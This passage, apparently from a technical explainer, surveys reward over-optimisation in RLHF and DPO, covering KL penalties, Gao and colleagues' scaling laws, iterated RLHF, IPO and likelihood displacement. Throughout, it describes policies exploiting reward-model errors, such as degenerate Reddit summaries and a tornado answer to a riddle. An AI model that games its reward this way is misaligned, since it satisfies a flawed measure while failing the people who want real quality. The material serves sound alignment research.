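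The accident with the reversed reward, which produced sexually explicit text, was almost the opposite of this experiment. In the accident, the policy maximised −r − beta × log( policy / reference ), so training pushed it toward text with the lowest reward r while the penalty kept it close to natural language.

The penalty did not protect against a reward for the wrong kind of text. Ziegler and colleagues suggested a different safeguard, modelled on the cord that Toyota's workers can pull to stop a production line. It would have let any labeller who noticed a problem halt the training.

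### What people thought of the summaries

A sentiment classifier is too crude to be the only reward for a deployed policy. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* studied a more realistic reward, a model trained on people's comparisons. The policies summarised Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. The researchers trained them against one early reward model, using different betas, and asked labellers to compare their summaries with those written by the original posters.

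As the policies moved away from the reference model, labellers at first liked their summaries better. Beyond a certain distance they liked them less, although the reward model predicted that they would like them more. Eventually its predictions were anti-correlated with people's preferences. In his course on post-training, Lambert describes this as the recurring pattern in RLHF runs, where the training reward keeps rising while other evaluations peak and then decline.

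The team published summaries from a policy that had moved about 250 nats from the reference. In one, a landlord "stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair". In others, an employee and a man who wanted to take up gymnastics also stubbornly postponed things. The summaries then contained a complaint that this was "negatively effecting" something, usually in two respects, followed by a request for help changing a "dumbass" policy or behaviour, often ending with "pls halp".

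Over 48 tokens, 250 nats is more than 5 nats per token, so the policy typically gave each token it wrote about 180 times the probability that the reference model gave it. In Ziegler's cheerful continuations, at 10 nats, the factor was about 1.5.

Even so, the team noted that the summaries still gave the rough gist of each post, and a reader could tell which one was about the broken fridge and which was about gymnastics. The policy wrote every summary in the same style but varied the content. A plausible reason is that this reward model was trained on comparisons in which the better summary usually matched its post, so a summary that ignored the post would have scored badly. What a policy writes far from the reference model depends on what its reward fails to measure. The policy trained on the sentiment classifier kept almost nothing except cheerfulness because the classifier measured almost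 nothing else.

The summaries were also long, and the project's final reward models were still biased towards length. When labellers edited a summary to make it better and shorter, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the edited version higher 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time.

The same project tested whether log probability under the supervised model could predict which of two summaries labellers would prefer. When both summaries came from a policy moderately trained on human feedback, the prediction matched the labellers' choice no more than half the time, which is no better than chance. The reward models agreed with labellers 62% of the time. Even so, text that is very unlikely under the reference model may well be bad.

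These models date from 2020 and had at most 6.7 billion parameters, so their distances are only of historical interest. The same number of nats would mean something quite different for a long answer or with a better reward model.

### A held-out reward model and the square root of distance

Asking people to judge a policy at many points in its training is slow and expensive. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) used a cheaper check adapted from ordinary machine learning. They split Anthropic's comparison data in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They trained policies against one reward model and used the other only to score those policies.

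The two scores agreed closely until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used in training gave higher scores than the held-out one, so some of the apparent improvement came from peculiarities of one half of the data. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones.

Agreement between the two models is weaker evidence than disagreement, because models with similar training can make the same mistakes. Bai and colleagues call the experiments inconclusive for this reason. They also give an example of a mistake that similar models might share. Their researchers wrote two answers, and the reward models strongly preferred the worse one, which read well but contained subtle errors. Bai and colleagues suspect this happened because the models had trained only on text from language models. If so, the example supports premise 2, that the reward is reliable only on responses like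 those in the reward model's training data, and shows that a response can be fluent and still differ from that data.

Crowdworkers also compared snapshots of some policies directly. The policies' ratings rose substantially during training, but not in line with the reward model's scores. Bai and colleagues attribute a significant part of the mismatch to the change in what the policies were writing.

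They also found that, for much of each training run, the reward model's score rose roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence. Doubling the gain in score therefore took about four times the divergence.

Bai and colleagues explain why the reward score rises with the square root of the divergence by considering a small change to the policy. The reference model wasn't already tuned to the reward, so a small step in a useful direction raises the score in proportion to the size of the step. The divergence is a smooth function that is zero at the reference model and positive everywhere else, so near the reference it grows with the square of the step. The step size, and therefore the gain in score, grows with the square root of the divergence.

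The optimal policy from the previous section gives the same relation with exact numbers. Suppose that the scores of the reference model's responses follow a bell curve with standard deviation s. Multiplying the reference probabilities by exp( r / beta ) moves the whole bell curve up without changing its width, and the results are

gain in average score = s² / beta, and KL = s² / (2 × beta²), so gain = s × √(2 × KL).

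A divergence of 2 nats raises the score by two standard deviations, and 8 nats raises it by four, with each further nat adding less than the one before. The policy stops moving away from the reference when one more nat would raise the score by exactly beta, the penalty per nat, because beyond that point the added penalty would exceed the gain.

The penalty had little effect on the score in Bai and colleagues' experiments. They set beta to 0.001, and the divergence typically stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty lowered the score by less than 0.1. Under the Bradley–Terry assumption, a 0.1 difference in score between two responses means that judges prefer the higher-scoring one 52.5% of the time. Bai and colleagues remarked that the penalty "might actually be wholly unnecessary". Their policies remained useful assistants mainly because training ended before they had moved too far from the reference.

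### Fitting the rise and fall of true quality

The square-root relation describes the reward model's score, but a developer wants to know what happens to real quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by using another model in place of human labelers, which avoided paying for human labels at every step.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" treated the scores of the six-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. Smaller reward models, called proxies, were trained on the labels, and policies were optimised against the proxies. The gold model could then score any policy at any stage. Its scores were rescaled so that the starting policy averaged zero and the standard deviation was 1.

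The experiments used two optimisation methods, reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the starting policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. It involves no training, but it still defines a new distribution of responses, whose divergence from the starting policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, or 3.6 nats for n = 100.

With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell as the policy moved away. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fitted well:

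best-of-n: gold score = d × ( a − b × d )

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × ( a − b × log d )

Here a and b are constants fitted to each set of results. The constant a sets how fast quality improves at first, and b, which is unrelated to the penalty's beta, sets how strongly that improvement reverses.

For reinforcement learning, the slope of the curve is a − b × log d − b. The slope is zero at the peak, so log d = a/b − 1 there and the gold score is b × d. Suppose a is 0.6 and b is 0.2, which are invented values that give curves of a realistic shape. The peak is then at log d = 2, so d is 7.4, the divergence is about 55 nats and the gold score is 1.48. The right-hand column of the table shows the results if a better reward model lowers b to 0.15.

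| KL divergence (nats) | Gold score, b = 0.20 | Gold score, b = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 1.17 | 1.35 |
| 25 | 1.39 | 1.79 |
| 55 | 1.48 | 2.22 |
| 100 | 1.39 | 2.55 |
| 200 | 0.99 | 2.87 |
| 400 | 0.02 | 3.01 |

With b at 0.2, the first 10 nats bring almost four fifths of the possible improvement. The score is within 6% of its peak between 25 and 100 nats, and by 400 nats it has fallen back to its starting value. With b at 0.15, however, the score peaks at almost exactly 400 nats.

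A modest improvement in the reward model can turn a harmful distance into the best one, so no particular distance is safe in general. In the reinforcement learning experiments, *a* was about the same for reward models from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, while *b* fell steadily as size increased. Policy size mattered much less. Policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at nearly the same divergence, though the larger one had less to gain.

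Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. Their reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at zero, so it can't be right very close to the reference model. However, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) successfully fitted it to DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score.

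The fall after the peak is the most useful part of these results for judging premise 2. Suppose the proxy score were just the gold score plus random noise, and the gold score and the noise followed bell curves with the same variance. Selecting responses with high proxy scores would then select equally for quality and for lucky noise. The gold score would rise by one point, on average, for every two points of proxy score, so more optimisation would never make the policy worse.

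A real decline requires either errors with heavier tails than a bell curve, so that the very highest scores are mostly mistakes, or a proxy that becomes less accurate on text unlike its training data. Gao and colleagues think the second explanation accounts for most of the fall. Their example is a reward model that learns from ordinary answers that longer is better and keeps rewarding length long after it has stopped helping. The curves fit this explanation but don't rule out heavy tails.

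In one example of best-of-n sampling, the prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and the proxy was a very small reward model, with 12 million parameters. Of ten samples, the highest-scoring by the proxy was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Of a hundred samples, it was a sentence about a tornado stirring up winds full of sharp debris, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34.

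The starting policy wrote the tornado answer by itself, in fluent English, and the selection moved only 3.6 nats from that policy. This counts against the stronger part of premise 4, that closeness keeps the reward trustworthy, because here closeness only kept the answer readable.

The riddle also shows that the gold model makes mistakes. The best of 30,000 samples described a pothole as a structural vulnerability through which water does damage, and the gold model scored it 0.55, higher than the sponge answer. Gold scores also come from a model, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that reward models tend to have correlated errors and that none of their measurements capture the gap between the gold labels and what people want.

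### Does the penalty do more than stop training early?

Nearly all of Gao et al.'s reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty. They varied the penalty in the rest, and the result fits poorly with the standard argument.

At any given distance from the starting policy, the gold score was the same whatever the value of the penalty coefficient, beta. A larger beta made the policy settle at a shorter distance, whereas an unpenalised policy reached the same score at that distance and then got worse as it moved further away. Gao and colleagues concluded that the penalty had the same effect on true quality as stopping the training early.

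The penalty raised the proxy score at each distance from the reference. This was expected, because the penalised optimum has the highest average reward of all policies with the same divergence. But the gold score did not measurably improve, so the policy had in effect become more efficient at exploiting the proxy's mistakes.

According to Premise 4, a KL penalty prevents the policy from leaving the region where the reward is reliable. These results support the idea that distance matters, since the gold score depended only on distance within this set of runs, but not that a penalty is the only way, or even an especially good way, to limit it. A developer could instead have saved checkpoints regularly and kept the one at the right distance.

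They also suggest a different reading of Ziegler's gibberish. Those samples came from a policy that had finished training without any constraint, and an earlier checkpoint of the same run might have been both cheerful and readable. The experiment showed that a policy needs some limit, but that limit could have been early stopping.

The finding shouldn't be taken further than that, for several reasons. Gao and colleagues warn that it may be particularly sensitive to their training settings. Their unpenalised runs were also still somewhat constrained, because the training algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), limits how far the policy can move from a recent version of itself, which slows its drift from the starting point. Gao and colleagues don't know why this indirect limit seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty.

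The gold scores also wouldn't reflect a benefit of the penalty that neither reward model detected, such as more natural text. Human readers might have seen a difference, but the experiment didn't include any.

The penalty has a practical advantage even if it only imitates early stopping. With a large enough beta, the policy eventually stops moving away from the reference, so a run that goes on too long does less harm. Someone who relies on early stopping has to watch the run and choose when to end it, while the proxy score keeps rising. The advantage is limited, because choosing beta also requires knowing where quality peaks. Both methods depend on an independent measure of quality, such as human comparisons or a held-out reward model.

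Divergence is also a poor measure for comparing methods. Reinforcement learning diverged far more than best-of-n sampling to reach the same improvement, and it also diverged further before it started doing damage. Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which increases the divergence without affecting the proxy or gold score. A small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially while adding few nats. When they plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike.

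### How the amount of preference data limits the useful distance

If the right distance depends on the reward model, it should also depend on how much data the reward model has learned from. Gao and colleagues found that it did, but they found no simple formula for the relationship. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, their reward models were hardly better than chance. Training on 8,000 different comparisons helped considerably, but going through the same 2,000 four times didn't.

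In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive a formula from a simplified model in which the true rewards of different responses are independent draws from one bell curve with standard deviation s. Choosing the best of N responses then gives an expected gain of at most s × √(2 log N) and moves the distribution about log N nats away from choosing at random. The limit on the gain therefore again grows roughly as the square root of the distance moved.

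To choose the best response, however, a policy needs to know which it is. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and in this world they reveal nothing about any others. However far the policy moves, it can't do better than the best of those. The gain is therefore at most

s × √( 2 × min( KL, log(1 + 2M) ) ),

if every labelled response is relevant to the prompt. With 3,000 comparisons, the limit on useful divergence is 8.7 nats and the greatest possible gain is 4.2 standard deviations. With 300,000 comparisons, the limits are 13.3 nats and 5.2 standard deviations. A hundred times as much data buys less than 5 more nats of useful distance.

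Real reward models generalise from labelled responses to new ones, so these figures are not suitable settings for a training run. The prediction to test is that, at the best distance from the reference, true quality should grow with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues repeated Gao's design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and used 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses to each.

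The predicted curve explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gold score with noise-free labels, and about 95% or 96% with noisy ones. It fitted far better than a straight line or a square root. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm did about as well, so the curve's exact form is less certain than the general finding that returns from more data diminish very quickly.

Half of these experiments used best-of-n sampling. In the other half, Aouad and colleagues reweighted the 8,192 responses by the exponential of their proxy scores, which approximates the penalised optimum without any training. Both methods gave the same pattern. Every response came from the reference model, so gibberish on the scale of Ziegler's was very unlikely. The limit they found is on how well a reward model can choose among ordinary responses. A penalty that keeps the policy within what the data support doesn't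 make the reward model any better at that choice.

### Over-optimisation when the reward model is retrained

More data helps most when it covers what the policy has started to write. Bai and colleagues tested this by training two reward models, each on about 44,000 comparisons. The first learned only from comparisons of responses by early models. The second learned from an even mixture of those comparisons, comparisons of responses that an earlier reward model had selected, and comparisons of responses by policies already trained with reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained against the second reward model.

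Gao's formula can be used to estimate how much repeated retraining could help. If a policy covers the total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, and a and b stay the same, the gold score is higher by b × d × log k than if it covers that distance in one round. In the example with b at 0.2 and a peak at 55 nats, four rounds would add 2.05 to a score of 1.48. This estimate assumes that the square roots of the divergences add up across rounds and that each new reward model is as good around the current policy as the first one was around the reference model. Gao and colleagues did not test either assumption.

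Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF. In each round they collected new preferences on the latest policy's responses, retrained the reward model and optimised a policy against it. The gold model had seven billion parameters, the policy had 410 million and most of the reward models had 70 million, so the experiment is small by present standards.

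In the first round, the gold score dropped below zero once the divergence passed about 200 nats, while the proxy score stayed high. A gold score below zero means the policy was worse than average by the gold model's standard. A KL penalty applied throughout, but with a beta of 0.0001 it subtracted only 0.02 from the score at 200 nats. By the fourth round, the same kind of policy kept a positive gold score even at large divergences. Most methods gained little after the third round, and nothing the team tried eliminated over-optimisation completely.

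The best results came from training each reward model on all the comparisons collected so far and starting each round from the supervised model. When Wolf and colleagues started each round from the previous round's policy instead, the policy over-optimised again in the second round, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth, even though its reward models were trained on newer data. They attribute this to a loss of entropy from the prolonged training, which left the policy's outputs too similar for it to find better ones. Averaging the old and new parameters at the start of each round helped, but the most over-optimised runs still did not recover.

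A better reward model can therefore let a policy move further from the reference model safely, but it may not help a policy that has already collapsed. A policy that has stayed close to the reference can still benefit from the next reward model, an advantage that Gao's comparison at equal distances could not measure.

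## Direct preference optimisation: closeness built into the loss

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on a fixed collection of response pairs, with the better response in each pair marked by a judge. Unlike RLHF, it doesn't need a separate reward model or new responses from the policy during training. The loss includes the reference model's probabilities, so there is no separate penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues derived this loss in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) from the same penalised objective that RLHF maximises. In theory, DPO therefore keeps the policy exactly as close to the reference model as RLHF does at the same beta, but in practice the constraint is looser and can fail even on the responses in the training data.

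### From the optimal policy to a loss on pairs

The formula for the optimal policy gives each response a score of beta × log( policy / reference ) + beta × log Z. Nobody can compute Z for a real language model, but the Bradley–Terry assumption uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so beta × log Z cancels. What remains is beta times a margin, m:

m = log( policy(chosen) / reference(chosen) ) − log( policy(rejected) / reference(rejected) )

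loss = −log σ( beta × m )

This is the loss for training a reward model, with beta times a log ratio in place of the score. Rafailov and colleagues call that product the implicit reward. They prove that, under mild assumptions, any reward can be written in this form after adding a constant that depends only on the prompt. The margin is the change from the reference model in the log odds of the chosen response against the rejected one.

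Beta determines how far the model must move to fit the labels. If 80% of judges prefer the chosen response, the loss is lowest when beta × m equals log(0.8 / 0.2), or 1.39. The odds of the chosen response against the rejected one then shift by a factor of 4 when beta is 1, and about a million when beta is 0.1.

A training step moves the parameters in the direction

beta × σ( −beta × m ) × ( gradient of log policy(chosen) − gradient of log policy(rejected) ).

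Suppose a user asks the question about paracetamol, and the reference model gives the short answer with probability 0.6, the longer one with 0.3 and a refusal with 0.1. A judge prefers the longer answer to the short one. The policy has one adjustable logit for each response, and exponentiating the logits and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives the probabilities. Training starts at the reference model, so m is 0, the loss is 0.693 and the weight σ( −beta × m ) is 0.5. With a beta of 0.1 and a learning rate of 1, the first step adds 0.05 to the longer answer's logit and subtracts 0.05 from the short answer's. The longer answer rises from 30% to 32.0%, the short one falls from 60% to 57.9%, and the refusal, which the judge never saw, rises from 10% to 10.1%. The margin m is now 0.1 and the loss is 0.688.

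The weight shrinks as the margin grows. It falls to 0.12 when beta × m is 2, which means a margin of 20 at a beta of 0.1. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could make the model degenerate. This is probably because the log probability of the rejected response has no lower limit, so an unweighted step keeps pushing it down at full strength no matter how improbable the response already is.

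DPO worked well in the original paper's tests, on models of up to six billion parameters. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for reinforcement learning with PPO. When the reward was a known sentiment classifier, DPO achieved higher reward than PPO at every level of divergence from the reference model.

### What the loss leaves free

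The policy affects the loss only through the ratio of two probabilities. The table compares three invented policies that training on the paracetamol pair might produce. It uses the gibberish string that has a probability of e^−60 under the reference model.

| | Longer answer (chosen) | Short answer (rejected) | Remainder | DPO loss, beta 0.1 | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 30% | 60% | 10% refusal | 0.693 | 0 |
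| Policy A | 75% | 15% | 10% refusal | 0.585 | 0.5 |
| Policy B | 3% | 0.6% | 96.4% refusal | 0.585 | 2.1 |
| Policy C | 3% | 0.6% | 96.4% gibberish | 0.585 | 58 |

Under all three policies the longer answer is five times as likely as the short one, so the loss is the same. Yet in B and C the answer the judge preferred has lost nine tenths of its probability. An explicit KL penalty with a beta of 0.1 would subtract 0.05 from A's reward, 0.2 from B's and 5.8 from C's. The penalty differs between the policies because RLHF computes it on responses sampled from each policy. DPO computes log ratios only for the responses in its data.

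The proof that DPO and RLHF have the same optimum avoids this problem by assuming that the comparisons cover every response, which no real dataset comes close to doing. In *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of these methods, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) note that DPO satisfies the KL constraint only at the optimum and does not enforce it during training. They also report a theorem by Song and colleagues that, to be sure of reaching the optimal policy, offline methods such as DPO need data that cover the responses of every possible policy, whereas online reinforcement learning needs data that cover only those of the optimal one.

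If each response had its own logit, training on this pair would never reach policy B or C, because each step would raise the probability of the chosen response. A neural network doesn't have a separate logit for each response, so a change that affects one response affects others too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* demonstrates this effect with a small recurrent network that chooses among three actions at each step. After training on a single preference between two sequences, the network assigned substantial probability to sequences outside the data, while the probability of those in the data fell. This happened with DPO and two related losses.

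### One-sided preferences and IPO

The constraint can disappear even on the responses in the data. If every judge prefers the chosen response, no finite margin minimises the loss, which keeps falling as the rejected response's probability goes to zero, whatever the value of beta. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that small samples make this common. If 80% of people prefer one response, three judges will all choose it about half the time, and with only one label per pair, every pair looks unanimous.

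A reward model trained on the same labels would also need infinite scores to fit them perfectly. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF is less affected because developers regularise the reward model, so that it underfits the labels and its scores stay moderate. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection.

Their proposed repair, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces the logistic loss with a squared one:

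loss = ( m − 1 / (2 × beta) )².

At a beta of 0.1, IPO's target margin is 5, so the odds should shift by a factor of 148, and any larger shift raises the loss. If two responses start out equally likely and judges always prefer one of them, IPO's optimum gives the preferred response 62% of the probability at a beta of 1 and 99.3% at 0.1, while DPO's gives it 100% at both. In a simulation with three options and a consistent ranking, 18,000 training steps with DPO put all the probability on the top option at every beta tested, while IPO stayed near the reference when beta was large. Language models aren't trained on three pairs for that long, so the simulation shows the result DPO's loss favours after long training, not how far an ordinary run moves the model.

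IPO is still used for safety training. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) describes a method built on IPO and gives much the same reason for using it: DPO's implicit reward has no upper bound and can outweigh the KL term, whereas IPO's preferences are bounded.

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) identifies a drawback of the fixed target. IPO adds a constant to the reference model's log odds, and the constant may be too small to reverse them. If the reference model finds the rejected response 3,000 times as likely as the chosen one, a perfect IPO fit at a beta of 0.1 still leaves the rejected response 20 times as likely. IPO also doesn't constrain responses outside the data. In an appendix, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that if a third response never appears in the comparisons, infinitely many policies minimise the loss, because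 the loss fixes only the ratio between the probabilities of the other two.

### Likelihood displacement

Several groups had noticed that DPO often lowers the probability of both responses in a pair. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) used the term "likelihood displacement" for the fall in the chosen response's probability, and investigated where that probability goes. They began with the simplest case they could construct, a single prompt with one-token answers. The model had to say whether it agreed with a statement in the prompt.

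Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" reduced the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and much of that probability moved to forms of "Yes". Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" cut the probability of "Sure" by more than half and made "Maybe", "No" and "Never" more likely. Some displacement was harmless. When the same model was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of the exact token "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the gains went to variants such as lowercase "yes".

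Razin and colleagues explain this by how a model computes its probabilities. The model turns the prompt into a vector, and each token in the vocabulary has a vector too. A token's logit is the inner product of the two. A DPO step moves the prompt's vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's, which raises the logit of any token whose vector points the same way.

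A simplified example with invented numbers shows how "Yes" can gain probability. Suppose the tokens lie on a scale of agreement, with "Yes" at +1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. "No" minus "Never" is +1, so training the model to prefer "No" moves the prompt's vector towards agreement. If the model starts with 85% on "No", 10% on "Yes" and 5% on "Never", moving the vector one unit changes these to 53%, 46% and 1%. A second unit raises "Yes" to 86%. The odds of "No" against "Never" improve at each step, as the loss requires.

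The more similarly the model represents the two responses, the less of the update goes towards the chosen one. Razin and colleagues measured this similarity with a score computed from the model's internal vectors for the two responses. When they trained models on subsets of 512 pairs from a standard dataset, the score perfectly ranked the subsets by how much probability their chosen responses would lose. An earlier candidate, the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, had almost no predictive value.

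They then tested a realistic safety task with Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests. They sampled two responses from each model to every prompt in a collection of unsafe requests. A judge model marked refusals as better than compliance, and a reward model broke ties. DPO on these pairs made both models refuse less often, even though the preferences favoured refusal. Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%, with similar falls on held-out prompts.

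For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so training the model to prefer one over the other resembled training it to prefer "No" over "Never". Training only on pairs in which both responses complied had the same effect.

The loss contained the probabilities of a reference model that complied with 26% of these requests, yet the trained policy complied with 67%. That increase requires a divergence of only about 0.4 nats per prompt, so an explicit penalty would have been small too. But in RLHF, a reward that favoured refusals would have counted against every compliant response the policy sampled. DPO sampled no responses from the policy during training, so its loss did not reflect the rise in compliance.

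### Over-optimisation across KL budgets

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that over-optimisation occurs in DPO even though there is no separate reward model to exploit. The experiments used Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, trained to summarise Reddit posts with DPO, IPO or SLiC, which uses a hinge loss. Each method was run at seven values of beta, and GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

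For all three methods, the win rate rose with the KL divergence from the reference model and then fell. Runs with a small beta, which allows a large divergence, did best after a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse. The smallest model diverged furthest from the reference model and got worse almost immediately. IPO ended at lower divergences than the other methods for the same beta, and with the largest model it showed little or no over-optimisation, which supports the case for a bounded target. A quadratic in the square root of the divergence fitted the win rates about as well as Gao and colleagues' formula, so the formula's success here is weak evidence of the same mechanism.

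Among models of the same size, neither the training loss nor how accurately the implicit reward ranked the preference pairs predicted the win rate. A developer using DPO therefore needs an independent measure of quality as much as one using RLHF does.

According to the same work, a fall in the chosen response's probability is not always a fault. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses before DPO begins. Those responses then resemble samples from the reference model, so the average of their log ratios is approximately minus the KL divergence from reference to policy, and it must become negative as soon as the policy changes. Win rates improved as this average began to fall and declined only after it had fallen further. This is compatible with Razin and colleagues' results, because the harm depends on which responses gain the probability that the chosen ones lose.

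### Repairs that keep the reference model

The most direct fix is to reward the policy for giving the chosen response a high probability. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, add the ordinary supervised loss, −log policy(chosen), to DPO's loss. They illustrate the effect with three responses, a, b and c, and one comparison in which a beats b. DPO's loss is lowest when b has zero probability, however the remaining probability is split between a and c, so a policy that gives the worthless response c half the time is optimal. With the supervised loss added, the only optimal policy gives a every time.

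Liu and colleagues also explain why increasing beta can't replace the supervised term. For any one pair, beta changes only the size of the gradient, while the supervised term changes its direction. In the example with "No" and "Never", the supervised term would pull the prompt's vector back towards "No".

Their theoretical justification starts from the cautious objective of finding the policy that does best against a reward model chosen to fit the comparisons while giving that policy as low a score as possible. This objective protects against responses that look good only because the data don't cover them, and under certain conditions it reduces to DPO plus the supervised term. But the extra term pulls the policy towards the chosen responses, which need not resemble what the reference model writes. It also tends to make responses less varied, as the example shows.

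In Razin and colleagues' safety experiment, adding a supervised term stopped refusals from falling. Training only on the 5% of pairs whose responses were least alike raised refusal rates more than the supervised term did. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but refusals fell again when more were kept.

Another group of repairs adjusts beta during training. In *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2025) choose beta separately for each pair of responses. They estimate how the policy would behave at a slightly smaller beta by extrapolating from the reference model's logits through the current policy's, and at a slightly larger beta by interpolating between the two. They use the smaller or larger beta for a pair if it would separate the chosen response from the rejected one more clearly. DPO already computes both sets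 of logits, so the method needs no extra runs of either model. The method beat most other DPO variants on chatbot benchmarks, including one that sets beta for a whole batch and one that updates the reference model during training. However, adjusting beta for each pair doesn't constrain responses that appear in no pair.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization*, question whether closeness in token probabilities is the right kind of closeness. "Hi there" and "Good morning to you" share no words but mean nearly the same, while "Hit there" differs from "Hi there" by one letter and means something else. They add a penalty on the difference between the internal representations of the model being trained and those of the reference model, which they estimate by training another network to tell the two sets apart. This consistently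 improved scores on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark on which a judge model compares answers with GPT-4's. But the representations come from the chosen and rejected responses in the dataset, so the penalty, like DPO's loss, does not directly measure how far the model has moved on other responses.

### Training without a reference model

Some methods remove the reference model altogether. Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) uses the loss

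−log σ( beta × ( average log probability per token of chosen − the same average for rejected ) − gamma ),

where beta is only a scaling factor and gamma is a target margin. Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) combines the supervised loss on the chosen response with a term that compares the odds of the two responses, and so merges instruction tuning and preference training into a single stage.

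These methods produce coherent text without a reference model, so closeness to one cannot be all that keeps a policy coherent. In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B with DPO, SimPO and other methods. SimPO's length-adjusted score on AlpacaEval 2.0 was between 3 and 6 points higher than DPO's for all four versions. The best SimPO model beat GPT-4's answers 46% of the time, which an incoherent model could not do.

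This is a serious objection to the claim that preference training needs a reference model, but a weaker one to the claim that the policy needs to stay close to its starting point, because the training settings restrict how far it can go. Yuan and colleagues used peak learning rates of 0.0000005 or 0.000001, 20 to 40 times lower than their rate for supervised fine-tuning. They trained on about 61,000 pairs once, in batches of 128, which makes fewer than 500 updates. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty improved true quality no more than early stopping did, which suggests that such a short run could provide much of the same benefit as a penalty.

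The losses also contribute. SimPO's gradient fades once the margin exceeds gamma, much as DPO's does, so neither loss keeps pushing a pair apart at full strength. ORPO's supervised term keeps raising the probability of complete, fluent responses. Because all these methods learn from existing text, the optimiser can't search for nonsense that happens to score well, the way it did in Ziegler and colleagues' unpenalised runs. A more demanding test would train a reference-free method for many epochs at a high learning rate.

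### When the reference model disagrees with the judges

Work in 2026 has moved towards using the reference model selectively. Yuan and colleagues focus on pairs where the reference model gives the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one. On these pairs, DPO's gradient fades once the policy has improved enough on the reference model, even if the policy still gives the rejected response the higher probability. They call this premature satisfaction. In their example, the rejected response's log-probability is higher by 3 nats under the reference model and by 1 nat under the policy, so the margin is 2. At a beta of 1, the pair's weight in the gradient has already dropped to 0.12.

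The example exaggerates how quickly the gradient fades. The standard losses in their experiments used betas of 0.01 or 0.1, and at 0.1 the weight on this pair would still be 0.45. But whole responses can differ by many more nats than this, so the problem can arise at small betas too.

A better reference model favours the rejected response in fewer pairs, but still in many. When Yuan and colleagues used a model already trained with SimPO as the reference, it favoured the rejected response in about 45% of pairs. Differences in response length may explain part of this, as in Xiao and colleagues' comparison of pairs.

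The proposed remedy, Hybrid-DPO, keeps DPO's loss for pairs where the reference model already gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. For the other pairs, it treats the reference model as neutral, so the policy has to make the chosen response more likely than the rejected one, not just improve on the reference model. With otherwise identical settings, the share of evaluation pairs in which the policy gave the chosen response the higher probability rose from 55.9% with DPO to 60.4% with Hybrid-DPO. A judge model preferred the Hybrid-DPO policy's answers to the DPO policy's 55.9% of the time.

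Yuan and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 41% over DPO on the main benchmarks, but that figure includes the effects of a stronger reference model and an additional target margin. On AlpacaEval with Llama-3, the method scored an average of 8.9 points higher than DPO with these two additions and 4.7 points higher without them.

Hybrid-DPO assumes that the judges are right. When a label is wrong and the reference model correctly favours the other response, Hybrid-DPO gives the pair more weight in training than standard DPO does.

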